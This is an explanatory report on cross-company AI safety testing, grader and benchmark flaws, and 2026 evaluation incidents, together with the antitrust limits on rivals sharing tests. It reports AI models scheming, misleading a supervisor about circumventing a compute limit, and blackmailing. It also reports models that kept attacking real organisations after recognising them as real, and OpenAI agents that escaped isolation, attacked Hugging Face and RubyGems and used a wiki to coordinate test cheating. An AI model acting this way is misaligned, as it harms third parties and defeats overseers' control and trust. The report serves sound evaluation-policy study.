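On the short factual questions overall, o3 and the two Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones, but o3 answered many more questions. Whether that was better depends on how bad a mistake is. If a right answer scores 1 point, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer −*k*, a model that gives *c* right answers and *w* wrong ones scores *c − kw*. Answering more questions at the same ratio raises the score if *c/w* is greater than *k* and lowers it if *c/w* is less than *k*. For pub quiz questions *k* might be below 1,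 and for drug doses it might be 10 or more. OpenAI said it preferred a refusal to a wrong answer when a model was unsure, but did not say by how much, so the test could not show which company had made the better choice.

OpenAI tested for scheming in 13 simulated environments that it had designed with Apollo Research, running each model 100 times in each. The simulations gave models an incentive to break a promise to a supervisor, to claim that they had finished an impossible programming task, or to sabotage an evaluation whose results threatened their funding. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest overall rates of scheming. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off, and o4-mini did about as badly. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

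OpenAI also counted the environments in which each model never schemed, schemed less than 5% of the time, or schemed less than half the time, because an average over all 13 environments can mislead. A model that schemed every time in one environment and never in the other 12 would have the same 7.7% average as a model that schemed 7.7% of the time in every environment. But the first model would have a specific fault that its developer might be able to find and correct, rather than a general tendency to scheme.

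By reading the models' reasoning, OpenAI found a difference that the scores could not show. When o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote this down plainly, while Opus 4 often avoided words such as "lying" even as it misled somebody. In one environment, Opus 4 got around a limit on its computing budget, and when a supervisor asked about this, it planned a technical explanation that would avoid admitting what it had done. A monitor that searched for open statements of intent would have caught o3 more easily. Both models also sometimes wrote that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic could not look for the same difference because it could not see o3's private reasoning.

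### Graders that marked good answers as failures

After reading the jailbreak transcripts themselves, OpenAI's researchers concluded that grading errors accounted for most of Claude's apparent disadvantage against o3 and o4-mini. The automatic grader recognised blunt refusals but often misclassified polite redirection as compliance. One prompt asked how a landlord could hide his prejudice against some tenants. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria that a landlord should apply to everybody, and the grader marked this as a failure. Such errors affected every model but were more common for Claude, probably because OpenAI had developed the grader while testing its own models, so it was better at recognising their refusals.

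The scoring method magnified these errors. OpenAI's main measure covered only the 10% of each model's responses that the grader rated most harmful. If a model answered all 1,200 prompts safely but the grader wrongly marked 24 answers as fully harmful, an average over all the answers would fall by only 2 percentage points. But all 24 errors would be among the worst 120 answers, so the score for that group would fall by 20 points. Focusing on the worst cases makes sense for safety, but it also gives the grader's mistakes more weight, so somebody has to read those cases before anyone trusts the score.

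In another test, one system prompt told the model to speak only in poems, and the user then described a friend's severe allergic reaction. Every model stopped writing in verse and gave emergency advice, which counted as a failure to follow instructions. OpenAI recognised that this was the better response, but a company that received only the final scores would not have known that the models were marked down for it.

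Anthropic's audit had a different grading problem because Claude marked the results, including its own. Claude also invented most of the situations and played the user. Hiding the models' names reduced the risk of favouritism, but a grader might still give higher marks to answers written in a style like its own. Neither company had the other's grader mark the same conversations, which would have been an easy way to check for this bias.

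### Why neither company trusted a direct comparison

Some of the tests were probably too easy for the other company's models, because they were built around weaknesses in the tester's own models and could miss different ones. OpenAI's testers had found the hardest multi-turn conversations by looking for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, then replayed the same prompts to Claude, so OpenAI expected Claude to do well on them. OpenAI and Apollo had developed most of the scheming environments against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic had written its blackmail scenarios with Claude's known problems in mind.

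The testing software put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Anthropic ran its main audit on a simple text-only system that it had built for Claude, and did not use OpenAI's own mechanism for calling tools. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all transcripts, most often by announcing that they would use a tool and then ending their turn. The software also discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns, so o3 and o4-mini had to continue long tasks without it.

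These faults could make a model look safer or less safe than it is. A model that tries to sabotage a system may look harmless because it gets the tool command wrong, while one that has only misunderstood the format may look dishonest because it claims to have used a tool when it has not. Bowman and colleagues thought the problem mattered most in the complicated tests of deception and self-preservation, and that it did not substantially change their conclusions about misuse or sycophancy.

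Both companies warned readers not to rank Claude against GPT on these results because nobody knows how far these biases cancel out. Comparisons between models from the same company are more reliable, since GPT-4o and o3 faced the same tests in the same software, though the missing reasoning still hurt o3 more. The results are most convincing where the two companies reached the same finding by different methods. Anthropic's audit, which used long invented conversations, and OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which used a fixed list of questions, both showed that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse than o3.

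### What the owners had missed and what they changed

OpenAI had already reported that weakness in earlier system cards, and it said the problems Anthropic identified generally matched its own research priorities. Anthropic had already described Claude's whistleblowing and blackmail. Neither report identifies a serious failure that the model's developer didn't already know about, so the exercise is weak evidence that cross-testing uncovers hidden dangers.

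The exercise tested behaviour that the model's owner had not been concentrating on. OpenAI said Anthropic's tests went beyond OpenAI's usual benchmarks in several specialised areas, including whistleblowing, so GPT-4.1's emails to journalists may be the best example of something OpenAI would not have looked for. OpenAI, in turn, recommended that Claude's high refusal rate receive specific attention. Anthropic said the results had taught it about limitations in its models, but did not say which ones were new to it.

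A later exercise could find more. These models had been in public use for some time, so customers and outside researchers had already found many of their faults. The companies also exchanged results before publishing and had little incentive to publicize embarrassing findings. Testing before release would give a rival a better chance of finding something new.

Both companies had released better models by the time the reports appeared. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August and claimed substantial improvements in sycophancy, hallucination and resistance to misuse. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 was significantly better on misuse and moderately better on sycophancy, and it changed its system prompts to reduce sycophancy further. The exercise probably contributed little to these improvements. GPT-5 came out only about a month after the tests ended, so most of the work on it must have been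 done earlier, and neither company attributed a specific fix to the other's findings.

The effect on testing methods is more plausible. Anthropic said the exercise had helped it find many ways to improve its evaluations. But it expected such close coordination to remain a small part of its safety testing, because the work required a lot of organising and expertise in unfamiliar models. It preferred to publish its tests for anyone to use, and in October 2025 it released Petri, which works much like the auditing agent. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run but wanted more standardised software for the next round, and suggested that government bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI could help. Shared software would have prevented many of the tool errors, but not the bias from building tests around one company's models.

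### Anthropic withdraws OpenAI's access

In early August 2025, after the tests but before the reports came out, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools. OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. The terms prohibit customers from using Claude to improve competing products.

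OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that the dispute had nothing to do with the joint exercise (*OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*). Nicholas Carlini, one of the Anthropic researchers behind the exercise, said he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access to Claude and hoped the companies would test each other's models more regularly.

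Even if the two events were unrelated, they involved the same kind of access. A company-wide ban blocks safety researchers as well as product engineers, and the two groups' requests may look much alike. To let only the researchers back in, Anthropic would need separate accounts for them and an agreement on how they could use the answers.

### The cross-testing agreement of 2026

In 2026 the companies discussed such an agreement, as The Information first reported on 21 September in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to SBS's Korean summary of the report, *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, lawyers for both sides had worked earlier in the year to complete a legally binding agreement to look for weaknesses and hidden risks in each other's models. Both companies declined to comment.

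Other accounts differed on whether the talks were still under way. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* said in its headline that the companies were in talks, although its text placed the discussions earlier in the year. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, also described ongoing negotiations whose details might still change. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reported that the deal was dead, citing a podcast that said the companies had abandoned it "for unknown reasons".

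The Information reported that the companies had "neared" an agreement, which supports something between these versions. Its source, a person with direct knowledge of the talks, could not establish whether the companies had completed the agreement before OpenAI's security incidents that summer, as AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* also reported. Neither company appears to have announced a signed agreement by early December 2026.

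The reported terms resembled those of the 2025 exercise. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to retain the other's data. A contract could have made access more reliable than it was in August 2025, although the reports mention no limit on either side's right to withdraw.

The promise not to retain data would have reduced the risk of adversarial distillation, since a rival cannot train a model on answers it has deleted. Depending on how the contract defined data, the promise could also have made the testing worse. OpenAI discovered its grading errors in 2025 by going back through Claude's answers, and both companies published long extracts that let readers judge the results. A tester that had to delete every answer immediately could not recheck its grading or publish extracts. The companies could have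 avoided this by letting the tester keep transcripts for a fixed period, or by leaving the transcripts with the model's owner.

Excluding unreleased models was a more serious limitation. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI agents attacked some of OpenAI's own systems and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The proposed agreement would not have given Anthropic access to those agents, so signing it would probably not have prevented the attack. At a conference on 15 September, Elon Musk proposed that rival developers review each other's models before release, which would have come closer to addressing this gap. But companies would have to show competitors their most valuable work before it reached the market, and Amodei has worried that cooperation between leading developers could break antitrust law.

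Both companies have since turned to outside evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four, including METR, in November. In October, Anthropic had offered six METR employees access similar to its own risk assessment team's, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic's staff may tell them almost anything except user data, legal matters and details of how the models are built. Anthropic cannot forbid publication, but it can ask METR to remove a few predefined categories of information.

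METR will therefore work inside both companies and could compare their alignment evaluations. But it will see much less of OpenAI than of Anthropic, because its first assessment at OpenAI covers only one large training run. Any comparison will have to account for that difference, much as the two companies had to account for unfamiliar software in 2025.

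## Whether shared learning makes evaluations better

METR's work inside both OpenAI and Anthropic will help other developers only if what METR learns leads to better evaluations. A better evaluation misses fewer real failures and raises fewer false alarms. It also gives similar results when repeated and predicts how the model will behave in use.

Improving a test in one respect can make it worse in another. A developer that adds a second test will miss fewer failures, but if each test wrongly flags a sound model 5% of the time, at least one of two independent tests will wrongly flag it almost 10% of the time. A repeatable test can also be wrong. A grader that scores polite redirection as compliance, as OpenAI's did in the 2025 joint exercise, will probably make the same mistake on the next run.

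Predicting behaviour in use is probably the hardest requirement. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it was hard to make sure results meant much outside the test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who works on evaluation, thinks tests are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex, because a test of several agents working together has far more sources of variation than a test of one model. Mallen still thinks the results provide fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they are not doing so for some long-term goal beyond it.

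### Why improvement is hard to trace to sharing

Suppose Anthropic sends Google a collection of jailbreaks, and Google's next model resists more attacks than the last one. Google will also have trained a new model, changed its filters and perhaps replaced the test, and any of these could explain the improvement. There is also no comparison group, because all six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) can receive the same information. The FMF claims concrete improvements only in general terms, so readers cannot tell whether sharing caused them.

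Missed failures are also hard to count. To calculate how often a test misses failures, a developer has to know the total number of real failures, including those nobody has found. A developer that improves its tests will usually find more failures, so its system cards may make its models look worse than before.

Testing would probably improve somewhat even if developers shared nothing, because every developer has newer models that can help check its tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that these models can inspect the questions, the marking and the failed attempts much more thoroughly, which makes flaws easier to detect than they were a short time ago.

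To measure the effect of sharing, a developer could train known faults into copies of a model and ask its testers to find them. It could then repeat the test with new copies after the testers had received a rival's methods. A second team could do both rounds without those methods, to show how much practice alone had helped. The share of planted faults that each team missed would be its actual miss rate, at least for faults like the planted ones.

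### What pooling does to the chance of a missed fault

Simple arithmetic shows what developers would gain or lose by pooling their tests. Suppose two developers' models share a fault, and each developer's own test misses it 20% of the time. If each developer tests only its own model, each model has a 20% chance of reaching the public with the fault. If the tests miss independently, the chance that both models reach the public with it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

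If the developers combine their expertise into one test that misses the fault only 10% of the time, each model's risk of being released with the fault falls by half. But because both developers use the same test, it will probably catch the fault in both models or in neither, so the chance that both are released with it rises from 4% to about 10%.

The developers could instead keep both original tests and run both on each model. A model would then keep the fault only if both tests missed it, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 + *r* × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.04 + 0.16*r*, where *r* is the correlation between the tests' misses. The tests miss independently when *r* = 0 and always miss together when *r* = 1, in which case the second test adds nothing.

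| Arrangement | A given model keeps the fault | Both models keep it | At least one keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer runs only its own test, misses independent | 20% | 4% | 36% |
| Both use one pooled test | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Both tests on both models, *r* = 0 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Both tests on both models, *r* = 0.375 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Both tests on both models, *r* = 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

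Running both tests is better than running the pooled test if *r* is below 0.375. At that value, the second test misses half of the faults that the first one missed. If the two teams consulted the same specialists and imagined the same attacks, *r* could easily be higher, in which case the developers would do better to build one test together.

The last column matters most for misuse, because an attacker who can choose between the two models needs only one with the fault. Separate testing leaves a 36% chance that at least one has it. Separate testing does make both models less likely to fail at once, which helps a hospital or bank that can switch to the other model but does little for people whom the attacker harms. Using different tests protects a given model only if somebody runs several of them on that model.

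Developers could get much of this protection without exchanging tests. Each could run only its own test and tell the other about any fault it finds. If the other can then confirm the fault in its own model, a fault goes undetected only when both tests miss it, so the risk is again 0.04 + 0.16*r*. Adding a pooled test to each developer's own would also work well. If the pooled test misses 10% of such faults and the developer's own test independently misses 20%, both would miss only 2%.

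These percentages are invented, and real values of *r* are hard to obtain. To measure *r*, two developers would need to test models with known faults and count the faults that both tests missed. The 2025 joint exercise could not measure *r* because nobody knew how many faults the models had.

### Two shared benchmarks with broken tasks

Developers have come closer to a common test for programming than for safety. Programming benchmarks also matter for safety, because OpenAI uses measures of programming ability in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its High and Critical thresholds. A marking error that fails a correct solution may cause the developer to miss a dangerous ability, while one that passes a wrong solution causes a false alarm.

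OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to correct an earlier benchmark. In each task, the model receives a description of a fault in a real software project and tries to repair the code, and hidden tests then check the repair. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI then chose 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) described an audit of 138 of these tasks, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious faults. The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was hidden tests that required details the task description didn't specify. One task's tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, so a model that chose any other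 name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description left out.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 often failed. That sample would have excluded tasks marked so leniently that almost any answer passed.

After GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's researchers considered almost impossible, the company also checked whether models had seen the answers in training. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task, trying to draw out details that they could know only from memory. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of certain tasks. OpenAI published the finding, which affected every company reporting scores on the benchmark.

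But not everybody changed how they used the benchmark after the finding. In June 2026, Meserole told Congress that recent advances were in line with long-term trends. His evidence included Claude Mythos's score of 93% on SWE-bench Verified, which was only slightly above an earlier forecast. If the score covered all 500 tasks, Mythos failed at most 35, so it passed at least 47 of the 82 that OpenAI had judged faulty. It may have guessed the hidden requirements or reproduced memorized answers. Either way, the score was poor evidence about a trend in ability. OpenAI, a member of the body that Meserole directs, had published its warning more than three months before he testified.

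In its February report, OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers. Other organisations also adopted the new benchmark. The Center for AI Safety, for instance, said in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it had decided to track the benchmark on a public dashboard and expected it to give a clearer signal of advanced ability.

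The day after OpenAI made its recommendation, a forum user objected in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which describes a check of 100 random tasks done with help from Claude. The most common fault was that the hidden tests barely checked the function the model was supposed to build. In one task the tests were wrong, so a model could pass only by writing incorrect code. Another user later audited the whole set and estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This user reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers but got no reply.

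Months later, OpenAI audited the benchmark itself. By then the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher, who made the final decision, classed 200 of them, or 27.4% of the benchmark, as broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and this review found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

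If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 75 of the broken ones. So some broken tasks lowered scores and others raised them, and nobody could correct the total by subtracting a fixed amount. The human reviewers were more than twice as likely as the AI agents to name lenient marking as a task's main fault, which suggests that automatic checks are better at catching tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient.

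Sharing a test had mixed effects here. OpenAI's endorsement helped spread a faulty benchmark to organisations that trusted its judgement, so they all relied on the same bad tasks. But because the tasks were public, an outsider could check 100 of them within a day. Nobody outside Anthropic could do the same for its private set of 33 questions on weapons knowledge. A private safety test could have just as many broken questions, and only the developer could notice. At the least, developers could ask an outside reviewer to check a random sample of their private questions and publish the share found faulty.

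### One contractor and several developers

Developers that buy tests from the same supplier can also share a fault without exchanging anything with each other. The testing company Irregular runs hacking exercises on unreleased models for several frontier developers. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during Irregular's exercises.

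The exercises were capture-the-flag tests, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network. One scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee reach a medium-sized company's sensitive data. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers made up a name for the company and checked whether anyone was using it, but missed a little-known website with the same name. The simulated network was also connected to the internet. In most runs the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful they targeted the real organisation.

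Anthropic had wrongly told its models that they had no internet access. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Irregular considers internet access necessary in some tests because real attackers use it, and has promised to record each exercise's setup and assumptions more clearly with its customers. Irregular's usual timetable of 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations probably contributed to the misunderstanding.

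Four of the six runs Anthropic identified used this scenario. The other two used different scenarios in the same contractor's environment, and each affected another organisation. Irregular says the incidents other customers disclosed had the same underlying cause as the one Anthropic described first. Its spokesperson called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation" issue, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reported that Google's model also confused a simulated organisation with a real one of the same name.

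Irregular's choice of name affected all four developers, even though they compete, write separate system cards and set their own thresholds, which shows how errors become correlated. The correlation *r* between two developers' tests may therefore be much higher than their published methods suggest, particularly if system cards do not say which supplier built which scenario. The fault was in how Irregular contained the models, so it does not show that the developers' tests missed the same dangerous abilities.

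Such a fault is also hard to notice. Irregular estimates that it led to incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The exercises are simulated attacks, so their records are full of activity that ordinary security software would flag. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer with 5,000 runs would have a 39% chance of having at least one case in its records. Four such developers searching their records together would have an 86% chance. However, a developer can have cases in its records and miss them if nobody searches. Anthropic had six cases among 141,006 runs, and they went unnoticed for up to three months.

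The incidents also gave evaluators rare evidence of how models behave outside a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, but did not stop. Mythos 5 suspected it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was not. A newer internal model stopped once it realised its target was real, though it had already gone further than Anthropic would have liked. Google says its model also stopped.

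Anthropic sees a possible pattern of newer models behaving better, but cautions that three separate accidents are not a controlled comparison. Irregular thinks the case shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the real website was so poorly protected that most frontier models could have broken into it. Irregular is probably right about the models' ability to break in, but that ability doesn't show whether a model would stop when it discovers that its target is real. Developers could test this safely with a simulation that gradually gives the model evidence that the target is real. Irregular's customers could then compare their models under the same conditions, which they cannot do with the accidents, partly because Google has not disclosed which version of Gemini was involved.

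### Whether an earlier warning would have helped

OpenAI's models were also involved in incidents unrelated to Irregular. In the best known, models in an internal evaluation got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally. Two months earlier, OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language.

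| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | Other developers knew by | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July | 30 July |
| Google's model at Irregular | May | Late July | 19 September | By 19 September |
| OpenAI's agents and RubyGems | 11 May | Unclear | 11 September | Attack, 12 May; OpenAI's part, 11 September |
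| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | Attack, 16 July; OpenAI's part, 21 July |
| OpenAI's models at UK AISI | Detected 28 July | Not disclosed | August | August |
| OpenAI's models at Irregular | Not disclosed | 29 July | 7 August | By 7 August |
| Meta's model at Irregular | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 5–6 August | 5–6 August |

The dates for other developers are the latest possible, since they may have received a private warning earlier. At least two more cases have too few known dates to include. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September. Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey report in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* that OpenAI agents had also taken over a German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages for cheating on tests, and that OpenAI kept this secret while it dealt with the Hugging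 Face attack.

No sharing agreement would have let Anthropic warn Google about Irregular's scenario in time. Claude reached the first real organisation in April and Gemini did the same in May, but neither developer nor Irregular noticed until late July.

RubyGems is a more likely case of a missed opportunity. Its security team publicly reported a major attack on 12 May, but outside researchers did not link it to OpenAI until September. If OpenAI had traced the attack in May, it would have had two months to strengthen its controls before the attack on Hugging Face. A public account might also have prompted its rivals to check their own records sooner. When Anthropic checked, it found all three of its incidents by the following day. A similar search in May would probably have found the April runs, and Irregular could then have withdrawn the scenario before other models used it.

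It is unclear how many incidents shared warnings would have prevented, because OpenAI and Meta have not said when their models went wrong at Irregular, and Google's runs may have come before any warning. The answer also depends on what OpenAI knew. Willison (2026) points out in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that either the company still could not find the attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face incident, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. Only the second would be a failure to share. If OpenAI could not find the attack, its monitoring had failed, and it would have needed better logs before it could warn anybody. OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement but said they had used RubyGems to reach the internet for harmless tasks.

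The clearest evidence that one developer's information improved another's testing comes from July. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on July 21. Two days later, explicitly in response, Anthropic began searching its own evaluation records, and it found a fault in its tests that had gone unnoticed for three months. It told Irregular on July 27, and Irregular notified OpenAI on July 29 and Google at about the same time. Irregular had fixed the problem before Anthropic's announcement on July 30.

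OpenAI made this disclosure publicly. Members of the Frontier Model Forum may have exchanged more detail in private, but no public record shows it. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, according to Capacity's *OpenAI AI model “lies and cheats” during test to exploit Hugging Face* (2026), and had announced the attack before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. Because Hugging Face could speak publicly, it put pressure on OpenAI that a confidential exchange might not have. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed nothing.

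A shared contractor can spread warnings as well as faults. Only Irregular knew which customers had used the scenario, so it could reach all of them without asking Anthropic to contact its competitors. Customers' contracts could require a supplier to warn every affected developer within a day or two of finding a fault in a common scenario. Irregular also wants companies to agree in advance on how to share transcripts of a model's actions, which may contain details about victims.

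Google's long silence probably caused no further incidents, because Irregular had already withdrawn the scenario. Google had also told the three affected businesses and the federal authorities. It compared the episode to a bug bounty exercise, in which researchers report weaknesses to the organisations concerned, and said the episode had caused no damage. But its silence left outsiders with the wrong impression of how far the fault had spread. In mid-August Irregular said it had waited to publish its account until all the relevant customers had commented publicly. Google made no public comment until *The Wall Street Journal* asked about the breaches in September. Anyone relying on Irregular's account to judge the risk of sharing a supplier would have known of only three affected developers, when there were at least four.

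A warning does not always prevent the next incident either. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, UK AISI detected unusual data transfers during its own tests of OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI, UK AISI staff stopped the evaluations and contained the activity within about an hour of noticing it. Close monitoring limited the damage, rather than general knowledge of the Hugging Face attack. After such an incident, developers may help each other most by sharing how they found it, since a search method that works on one company's records can quickly be tried on another's.

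### What airlines achieved by learning together

Other industries have pooled safety lessons for much longer. One of the best-known results comes from American aviation, one of the industries the Frontier Model Forum takes as a model. In the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers, unions and the government formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to cut the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years. Its members studied past accidents together, identified common causes such as flying a working aircraft into the ground, and agreed on changes to equipment, training and procedures.

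The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, reports that the risk of dying on a commercial flight in the United States fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits the team's work along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, so the decline can't all be attributed to shared learning. The FAA's main programme for combining airlines' voluntary safety data began only in 2007, near the end of that period. Joint study of publicly known accidents may therefore have contributed more than the exchange of confidential warnings.

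Aviation had several advantages that AI developers lack. Fatal crashes are public and hard to dispute, and an independent federal board investigates them, so the industry could see whether its changes were working. American airlines also make millions of flights a year, so even a small change in risk eventually shows up. AI developers have no comparable count of failures, and some 2026 incidents became public months after they happened.

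Aircraft also change slowly, so every airline that flies a particular type can use a lesson about a faulty part for decades. A lesson about one AI model may be out of date within months. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem that aircraft inspectors do not face. Lessons about testing equipment, contractors and record-keeping are likely to last longer than lessons about a particular model's weaknesses, so they are better suited to an aviation-style programme.

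The remaining difference is legal power. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive requiring every American operator of that design to inspect or repair its aircraft. Irregular's faulty scenario was similarly a single defect in something that several competitors used. But in July 2026, whether those competitors heard about it depended on Anthropic deciding to search its records and Irregular deciding to tell its other customers.

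## What competition law and confidentiality allow rivals to share

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had met directly to discuss Irregular's faulty scenario, their lawyers would have worried about what else might come up. A conversation about a broken test is usually harmless, but it can easily move on to how a new model scored, when it will be ready, and whether everyone should wait. Each of these subjects carries more legal risk than the one before.

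### Why talks among rivals are risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which requires the challenger to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies may then show that it also has benefits for competition, but the challenger can still win by showing that they could have achieved those benefits in a less restrictive way. Exchanging information is not automatically illegal, but it can break the law if it weakens competition, and it can be evidence of a secret agreement. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

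Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without a formal agreement. A single meeting at which one company reveals its plans to a competitor may be enough to count as one. Companies can defend a restrictive agreement if it promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains no unnecessary restrictions and leaves substantial competition. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, and American companies face them too if their conduct affects the European market.

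Safety concerns are a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of antitrust experts' opinions, thinks this case arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. If so, developers could defend a joint test by showing that it led to better models, but would struggle to defend a joint delay by arguing that competition was moving too fast.

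### From sharing a test to delaying a release

| What rivals do | Example | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share a test method | Anthropic shows Google how it grades answers for deception | Companies left out may find it harder to compete |
| Share a result on an unreleased model | OpenAI tells Anthropic that its next model failed a hacking test | The result may reveal the model's strengths or launch date |
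| Agree on a release threshold | Three developers promise to hold back any model above a certain biology score | The threshold may restrict products or exclude competitors |
| Agree to delay a release | Three developers postpone their next models by six months | Customers get new products later |

Sharing a test method carries the least risk because each company still decides what to build and when to sell it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a law-firm overview, compares sharing information about model vulnerabilities, incidents and defensive techniques to sharing cybersecurity warnings, which American authorities have long accepted. The risk grows if a group of companies keeps something valuable from its competitors. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, gave a consortium access to its Mythos model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. AI Central's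 *The “Safety” Cartel*, a critical commentary, reports that a ProMarket analysis argued this exclusive arrangement could break Section 1.

A result on an unreleased model is more sensitive. Suppose Anthropic tells OpenAI that its next model has failed a safety test and will be three months late. OpenAI might then postpone its own launch or cancel a price cut, even without an agreement between them. Overlapping ownership adds to the concern, since Google's parent, Alphabet, holds a stake in Anthropic and so profits when a competitor succeeds. A developer could reduce the risk by describing the fault and how to reproduce it, but leaving out the scores and the launch date.

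An agreed release threshold is a product standard, and courts often accept standards because they help customers compare products. But companies can use a safety standard against a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. They won by four votes, and the Supreme Court upheld the finding that Allied Tube, one of the steel conduit makers, had broken antitrust law. If SAFA sets release thresholds, giving outsiders real votes would therefore also reduce its legal risk.

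The effect of a standard also depends on whether companies may go beyond it. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the arrangement. The Commission did not object to some of the companies' other technical cooperation, including a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid and joint work on dosing software. AI developers could similarly share a test and agree on a minimum score, but agreeing not to test more thoroughly would risk a similar case.

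Agreeing to delay a release is the riskiest form of coordination because it directly limits what customers can buy. A developer may slow down on its own, and matching a rival's publicly announced delay does not by itself prove an agreement under American law, but public statements can still lead to a lawsuit. In September 2026, after Amodei's essay and the endorsements from other executives, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) described a claim that the companies had coordinated to slow development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?* reported that the plaintiffs want governments to write binding safety rules and that no court had established their allegations. The suit is mainly about the pace of development,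 so even a victory for the plaintiffs might do little to clarify whether rivals can share tests.

### What protection American law offers

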